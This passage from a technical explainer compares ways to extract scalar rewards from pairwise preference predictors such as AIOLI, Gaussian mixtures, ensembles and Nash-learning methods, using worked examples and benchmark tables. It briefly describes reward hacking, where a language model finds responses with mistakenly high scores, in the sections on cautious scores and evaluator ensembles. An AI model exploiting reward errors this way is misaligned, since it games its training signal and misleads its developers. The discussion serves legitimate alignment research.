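This happens because s is proportional to the length of x, while q is proportional to the square of that length. When q is large enough to dominate the equation, tanh(ŷ/2) is close to 2s/q, so the forecast is close to ½ + s/q. Doubling the length of x then halves the forecast's distance from ½.

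In He and Natenzon's terms, AIOLI divides the reward gap by a squared distance when q dominates, and squared distances violate the triangle inequality. The squared difference between a and c is 1, which exceeds the sum of 0.5 for the two adjacent pairs (0.25 each). He and Natenzon call a model without the triangle inequality a weak utility model and prove that such models are equivalent to weak transitivity.

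AIOLI's forecasts can therefore preserve the direction of each preference but reverse the order of their sizes. In the example, reading the log-odds as reward gaps would make a better than b by 1.74 but better than c by only 0.99, even though b is preferred to c. Under w̄, the reward gaps are 5.85 and 11.7.

The ranking result also holds for each copy of the discounted AIOLI that Xie and colleagues designed for drifting preferences, because the quadratic part is still quadratic after discounting. It does not necessarily hold for their full algorithm, which combines several copies with different memories. Each copy has its own w̄, so averaging their probabilities could create a cycle, as averaging over weight vectors can.

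## Getting a usable reward out of an improper predictor

To use an improper predictor for best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, a developer has to convert its pairwise forecasts into one score per response. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model need not follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided its scores rise with the true reward. Such scores rank responses correctly, which is enough for best-of-N, but reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores.

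The calculations below are derived here except where a source is named.

### Six ways to compute a score

The first two methods use the learner's internal state, and the other four need only its forecasts.

- Posterior mean: average the weight vectors over the mixture's posterior to get m, and score each response by m·φ(a). This is the response's expected reward, so it is the right score for a developer who wants the highest reward on average over what the learner doesn't know. It keeps no record of how uncertain the learner is.
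- AIOLI's quadratic minimizer: score each response by w̄·φ(a). This keeps the direction of every AIOLI forecast but loses AIOLI's caution about uncertain pairs.
- Average win rate: average the probabilities that the response beats each member of a reference set. The score is easy to explain, but it depends on who is in the set.
- Log-odds against a baseline: choose one response as the baseline and score every other response by its log-odds of beating it. With 16 candidates this takes 15 forecasts instead of 120. It ignores every forecast that doesn't involve the baseline.
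- Closest Bradley–Terry model: treat the forecasts as data and fit the rewards that minimize the average log loss. As with real comparisons, the result depends on how much weight each pair gets.
- Least-squares reward: choose the rewards whose gaps have the smallest total squared difference from the log-odds. With equal weights, this is the average log-odds from the earlier split, without the cyclic part.

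If the forecasts pass the cycle test, the last three methods return the same reward, up to a constant. The win rate then gives the right order but distorts the differences in reward. Suppose a, b and c have rewards 10, 4 and 0, and c is the only member of the reference set. Their win rates are 0.99995, 0.98 and 0.50. An even gamble between a and c has an average reward of 5, higher than b's 4, but a language model trained on the win rate would choose b because the gamble's average win rate is 0.75, lower than b's 0.98.

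The win rate and the least-squares reward can also lead to different rankings, because a single overwhelming win counts for far more in log-odds. A response that beats three opponents with probabilities 0.99, 0.45 and 0.45 has an average win rate of 0.63 and average log-odds of 1.40. A response that beats each of them with probability 0.70 has a higher win rate, 0.70, but lower average log-odds, 0.85.

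### Testing the methods on a cycle

In the previous section, a mixture of three weight vectors gave probability 0.593 to each of a over b, b over c, and c over a. AIOLI never produces a cycle, so only the other five methods apply.

| Method | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Win rate, each item once in the reference set | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
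| Win rate, b twice in the reference set | 0.523 | 0.500 | 0.477 |
| Log-odds against c | −0.38 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Log-odds against a | 0 | −0.38 | 0.38 |
| Log-odds against b | 0.38 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Closest Bradley–Terry model, equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closest Bradley–Terry model, c against a at half weight | 0.09 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Least-squares reward, equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three responses should sensibly tie, since they have the same expected reward and the forecasts treat them alike. Baseline scores break the tie arbitrarily, because the winner depends on which baseline the developer chooses. The order is b, c, a against baseline c, and c, a, b against baseline a. The win rate and the Bradley–Terry fit produce a tie only if the developer weights the responses equally. Counting b twice ranks a first, because a beats b.

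Baseline scores can contradict the predictor's ranking even without a cycle. In the earlier AIOLI example with B = 10, the log-odds were 1.74 for a over b, 1.74 for b over c, and 0.99 for a over c. With c as the baseline, b scores higher than a, although AIOLI predicts that a beats b with probability 85%. Baseline scores agree with the predictor's ranking for every choice of baseline exactly when the forecasts satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which neither AIOLI nor a Gaussian mixture guarantees.

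### What the extraction costs in log loss

Suppose a mixture has a Gaussian posterior under which the reward gap between two responses has mean 3 and variance 16. The mean reward gives the response with the higher mean a σ(3) = 0.95 probability of winning. The mixture averages σ over the distribution of gaps and gives 0.75. Both forecasts favour the same response, but if it loses, the log loss is 3.05 for the mean reward and 1.40 for the mixture. If it wins, the losses are 0.05 and 0.28.

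If the mixture's forecast of 0.75 is correct, its expected loss is 0.56. The mean reward's expected loss is 0.79, which is worse than the 0.69 from forecasting one half. Dividing all the gaps by 2.7 would correct this forecast but make others wrong. For example, a pair with a mean gap of 3 and no uncertainty should have a forecast of 0.95, but the division would lower it to 0.75.

The difference can be larger with AIOLI. In the same B = 10 example, the gap between a and c under w̄ is 11.7, so w̄ would incur a loss of 11.7 on an upset, compared with 1.31 for AIOLI's own forecast.

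The loss of calibration doesn't harm best-of-N sampling, which doesn't use the scores as forecasts, and 3 is still the correct expected gap. It matters when a developer reads σ(gap) as a confidence level, for example to decide which pairs to send to human judges.

The regret bounds for the mixture and AIOLI apply to their forecasts, not to a reward extracted from them. With the uniform starting distribution, the posterior mean is a proper predictor because it lies inside the ball of radius B and the learner can compute it before the pair arrives. The 2014 lower bound of Hazan and colleagues therefore applies to it. By the same bound, no rule for extracting a linear reward in advance can keep the mixture's logarithmic guarantee on every sequence.

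The lower bound implies much less about the quality of the extracted ranking. In the earlier example with M = 10, the learner can't tell whether to use the weights (3, 9) or (−3, 9), or to stay at (0, 9), which increases its log loss. But all three weight vectors favour the same item in each of the three kinds of comparison, so a better choice among them would not change any predicted winner. A developer can also use the mixture for forecasts and its mean for scores.

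### Ensembles that average scores and ensembles that average probabilities

According to *RewardUQ* (2026), the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty is to train several models separately, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. An ensemble resembles a mixture predictor with a few equally weighted members. Averaging the members' scores gives a single reward, but averaging their win probabilities gives an improper predictor, which can produce cycles.

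Averaging scores and averaging probabilities can rank a and b differently. Suppose nine of ten members score a above b by 1, and the tenth scores b above a by 12. The average gap is −0.3, so b has the higher average score. But the average probability that a wins is 0.66, because the tenth member's probability can't go below zero. Averaging scores gives the most influence to the member with the largest gaps, which may be large only because it trained for longer. Rescaling every member's scores to the same spread reduces this problem.

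Some developers average the parameters of several networks instead of their outputs. The two methods are equivalent for linear rewards. Averaging the parameters of neural networks still gives a single reward function, but it may be useless. In the two-parameter network described earlier, the parameters (2, 2) and (−2, −2) give identical rewards, but their average, (0, 0), gives every response a reward of zero. Averaging is safer when the networks' parameters are already close together.

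*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) compares ensembles that use the mean score, the worst score of any member, and a score weighted by uncertainty. The worst-case score depends on the free constant in each member's rewards. Suppose one member gives a and b rewards of 3 and 1, and another gives them 10 and 12. The minimum over members is 3 for a and 1 for b, so the first member determines both scores, only because its rewards are lower overall. If the developer first shifts each member's rewards to average zero for the prompt, the minimum is −1 for both responses.

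The evidence is mixed on whether disagreement between ensemble members reveals mistakes. Gleave and Irving (2022), as recounted in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that their ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Asking for labels on pairs where the members disagreed worked no better than choosing pairs at random. They attributed this partly to the members being too similar, since all of them started from the same language model.

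Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, found a clearer relationship between disagreement and accuracy with an ensemble that averages win probabilities. They used a language model to label 89,625 response pairs from the public dataset UltraFeedback and trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts. They then sorted 37,614 pairs from new prompts by how much the five models' probabilities varied. The averaged forecast picked the same winner as the labelling model for 92.0% of pairs in the tenth with the least disagreement and 59.4% in the tenth with the most.

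Disagreement was only moderately good at detecting individual errors. A randomly chosen wrong forecast had more disagreement than a randomly chosen correct one 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Part of this relationship may arise because pairs of responses with similar rewards are harder to predict and also produce more disagreement about probabilities. The sigmoid is steepest at even odds, so the same disagreement about rewards changes the probabilities more for these pairs.

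### Bayesian reward models and cautious scores

A Bayesian reward model puts a distribution on the parameters of one model instead of training several. *RewardUQ* describes a common version that uses a Gaussian prior and the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the posterior's peak. If only the final linear layer is uncertain, the mean reward then ranks every pair the same way as the forecast, as the previous section showed for Gaussian posteriors.

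The mean is not the only possible score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) looks for the single effective reward that should replace an uncertain one in training. The usual training objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, which limits how far the new model can move. One way of averaging over the uncertainty, which treats e^(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal, leads to the effective reward

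β ln(average of e^(r/β)).

If r is a response's uncertain reward, β log E[exp(r/β)] is never lower than the mean of r, because the exponential function is convex. For a Gaussian r with mean μ and variance v, the formula equals μ + v/(2β). With β = 1, a response with mean 2 and variance 1 gets 2.5, while one with mean 1.5 and variance 4 gets 3.5. Training would then favour the response whose reward is more uncertain. That is risky if the language model can find responses with mistakenly high scores, a problem known as reward hacking.

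*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) lists several methods that instead subtract a penalty for uncertainty, scoring a response by a lower confidence bound. With the same penalty of v/(2β), the two responses above would get 1.5 and −0.5.

Comparisons do not determine such a penalty, though, because the variance of a single reward includes uncertainty about the overall level. A developer can remove that uncertainty by penalizing the variance of the gap to a baseline response, but the choice of baseline can then change which response scores best. In the Gaussian example from the previous section, the mean rewards of a, b and c are 1.1, 0.1 and 0, the gap between a and b is certain, and the gaps between c and the others have variance 9. Suppose each response's score is its mean gap to the baseline minus half the variance of that gap. With b as the baseline, the scores of a,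 b and c are 1.0, 0 and −4.6, so a is best. With c as the baseline, they are −3.4, −4.4 and 0, so c is best. If the baseline is a response from the model before training, the penalty favors responses close to what that model would have written.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that outputs a probability distribution over ratings from 1 to 9 for each response. Training increases the probability that a rating drawn from the preferred response's distribution exceeds one drawn independently from the other's. After training, the developer can use the average rating under a response's distribution as its score.

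The pairwise comparison used in training and the average rating used in best-of-N can disagree. Suppose the model rates response a at 5 with probability two thirds and at 1 with probability one third, and always rates b at 4. In the pairwise comparison, a beats b two thirds of the time. But a's average rating is 3.67, so best-of-N would choose b. The same reversal makes Efron's dice possible.

The reported benchmark results are good, and they already include the effect of any such reversals because they use average ratings. The training set had 130,000 comparisons. Retraining the same 32-billion-parameter model with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1% to 2.1% across the benchmarks. Using the single most probable rating instead of the average lowered it much more, by 8.7% to 17.5%, because many responses tied.

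### Models that read both responses

A joint pairwise model takes both responses as input, so it can detect when one corrects an error in the other, and its forecasts need not come from a reward function. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reprints results for two 27-billion-parameter models from DeepSeek, one that takes pairs as input and one that scores single responses and is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

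| Benchmark | Joint pairwise model | Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench | 87.1 | 81.7 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.8 | 68.3 |
| PPE-Correctness | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| RMB | 58.2 | 57.9 |

The joint model's only large advantage is on Reward Bench, whose test examples are known to leak into training data. Without that benchmark, the joint model averages 62.9 and the Bradley–Terry model averages 64.3.

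Joint models also take a lot of compute, since ranking 16 responses requires running the model on 120 pairs. General preference models process each response only once, turning it into a vector v. They then compute the log-odds of a over b as v(a)·Wv(b), where the matrix W ensures that swapping a and b flips the sign. Such a model can represent cycles, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that for any fixed vector length, there are cycles for which the model cannot also represent a response that beats every member.

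The paper's hybrid model adds an ordinary reward gap to the log-odds from the vectors. The researchers trained all three types of model on a public set of about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, where most tasks involve picking the best of four responses. The table shows average accuracy, using the better of two vector lengths for the general and hybrid models.

| Starting model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model | Hybrid |
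|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

The hybrid is best in both rows, but the differences are about as large as those from minor design changes. Removing one constraint from a Llama version of the hybrid raised its average from 70.67% to 71.25%, which is higher than the result in the table. On the larger model, a predictor that can represent cycles but has no separate reward did no better than a plain reward.

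One part of the hybrid network outputs a scalar reward, which equals the least-squares reward only if the vector part averages to zero against all responses. This happens if the vectors average to zero, but in the trained Gemma model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). The vector part therefore also contains information about overall quality. To include that information in the reward of a, a developer has to add v(a)·W(average v). With this average, the correction can be as large as 0.53 in either direction, before the model's scaling factors.

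### Training a policy without a reward

A developer can also keep the pairwise predictor and change the goal of training. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. A policy here is a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses. In the procedure that *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes, the developer first fits a model of the probability that one response beats another, then searches for the policy whose worst average win rate against any rival is as high as possible. The method takes its name from the game-theory term for such a policy, a Nash equilibrium, which *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) describes as a strategy that competing policies cannot exploit.

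If one response beats all the others, the Nash policy always outputs that response, unless a penalty keeps it close to the original model. For the 0.593 cycle, the Nash policy outputs a, b and c each a third of the time and wins half its comparisons against any other policy.

The Nash policy can differ considerably from the one that maximizes the posterior mean reward. Raising a's reward by 0.3 under every weight vector, as in the previous section, changes the forecasts to 0.614 for a over b, 0.593 for b over c, and 0.568 for c over a. Although a now has the highest mean reward, the Nash policy writes c 41% of the time, a 34% and b 25%. It writes c most often because c beats a, and a rival that always wrote a would otherwise win too often. This protection against rivals lowers the expected reward by 0.2 compared with always writing a. If the cycle comes only from the learner's uncertainty,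 those rivals are exploiting gaps in the learner's knowledge rather than anything the judges want.

The equilibrium is also hard to reach. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* lists eight successors to Munos and colleagues' method. One of them, SPPO, draws several responses from the current policy, scores each response by its average win rate against them, and multiplies its probability by e^(η × win rate), where η is a step size. In effect, SPPO uses a scalar reward, but the responses used to compute it change whenever the policy does.

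On the 0.593 cycle, suppose the current policy produces a with probability 0.5 and b and c with probability 0.25 each. Against this policy, the win rates of a, b and c are 0.500, 0.477 and 0.523, so c becomes more common. This soon favours b, which beats c, and then a, which beats b. The policy circles the equal mix and moves slightly further from it in KL divergence with every update, although the average of all the policies so far approaches the equal mix. Developers usually deploy the last policy, not an average of hundreds. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* says that the last policy converges only with careful, conservative updates. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves convergence for an algorithm of this kind, but the term that keeps each update small makes it difficult to sample from the next policy. The paper describes this as an intrinsic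 computational difficulty of Nash learning.

The results so far are encouraging but modest. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports that on a summarization task, a model trained by Munos and colleagues' method won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained by ordinary RLHF, which corresponds to a lead of 69 Elo points.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* reports a newer experiment that combines SPPO with different preference models. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the win rate was 40.9% with a Bradley–Terry reward, 42.1% with a general preference model, and 46.8% with the hybrid model and a modified version of SPPO. The researchers also used these preference models to train a larger language model. Its win rate on a second benchmark rose from 38.4% to 48.8% with the Bradley–Terry reward and to 52.2% with the hybrid, so the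 Bradley–Terry reward achieved about three quarters of the hybrid's improvement.

The modified version of SPPO gives the reward part of the hybrid extra weight at first and gradually moves towards the full model. With the researchers' settings, the first of the three training iterations uses only the reward part, and in the third the cyclic part still has only about a quarter of the reward part's weight. So the best result came from a training signal that was mostly a scalar reward.

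### One auditable score or many pairwise preferences

A single score is useful in practice because people can check it. An auditor can read the 100 highest-scoring responses and look for errors, and a response keeps the same score whatever it is compared with.

A score also requires less data. If typical errors grow with the square root of the number of quantities to estimate, then for the same number of comparisons, estimating 120 log-odds, one for each pair of 16 responses, instead of 15 rewards makes them about 2.8 times larger. Joint and general preference models share information between pairs, so their disadvantage should be smaller. But Formenti and colleagues give a heuristic argument that preference models are easier for a language model to exploit than reward models are.

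Those who want to keep the pairwise preferences reply that the usual measures hide the information a score leaves out. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with five players and eight pairs. A transitive model predicts the wrong favourite in two of the pairs, but still predicts 64.6% of all the games correctly, compared with 66.7% for a model that gets every pair right. Duan and colleagues argue that such errors can be serious when a decision depends on one particular pair. The example is less persuasive because the two pairs had played only three games each, and a 2–1 result is weak evidence about who is better.

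A stronger objection concerns what an average score means when judges really differ. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) studied language models that make inconsistent choices. Earlier work treated the inconsistencies as noise around one ranking, but they fitted a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models and concluded that the choices combine several rankings, each consistent on its own. They warn that a developer who treats such preferences as a single function may average over rankings that different users would endorse.

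The posterior mean reward is open to this objection only when the members of the mixture represent different people or standards. If they represent one judge whose weights the learner hasn't yet learned, more comparisons will eliminate most of them, and averaging in the meantime does no lasting harm. The forecasts look the same in both cases, but a developer can distinguish the cases by collecting more comparisons of the same kinds of pairs from the same judges, because only cycles that come from the judges themselves should persist.

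Okahara and colleagues offer a compromise for cycles that persist. They use the posterior to compute a ranking of blocks, which orders groups of items only as finely as the evidence allows, and a graph of only the strongly supported pairwise preferences. They tested both on records of dominance contests between animals. For best-of-N sampling, a developer could choose any response from the top block. Reinforcement learning would still need a numerical reward, and if every response in a block got the same one, the language model could learn to produce whichever is easiest to generate.
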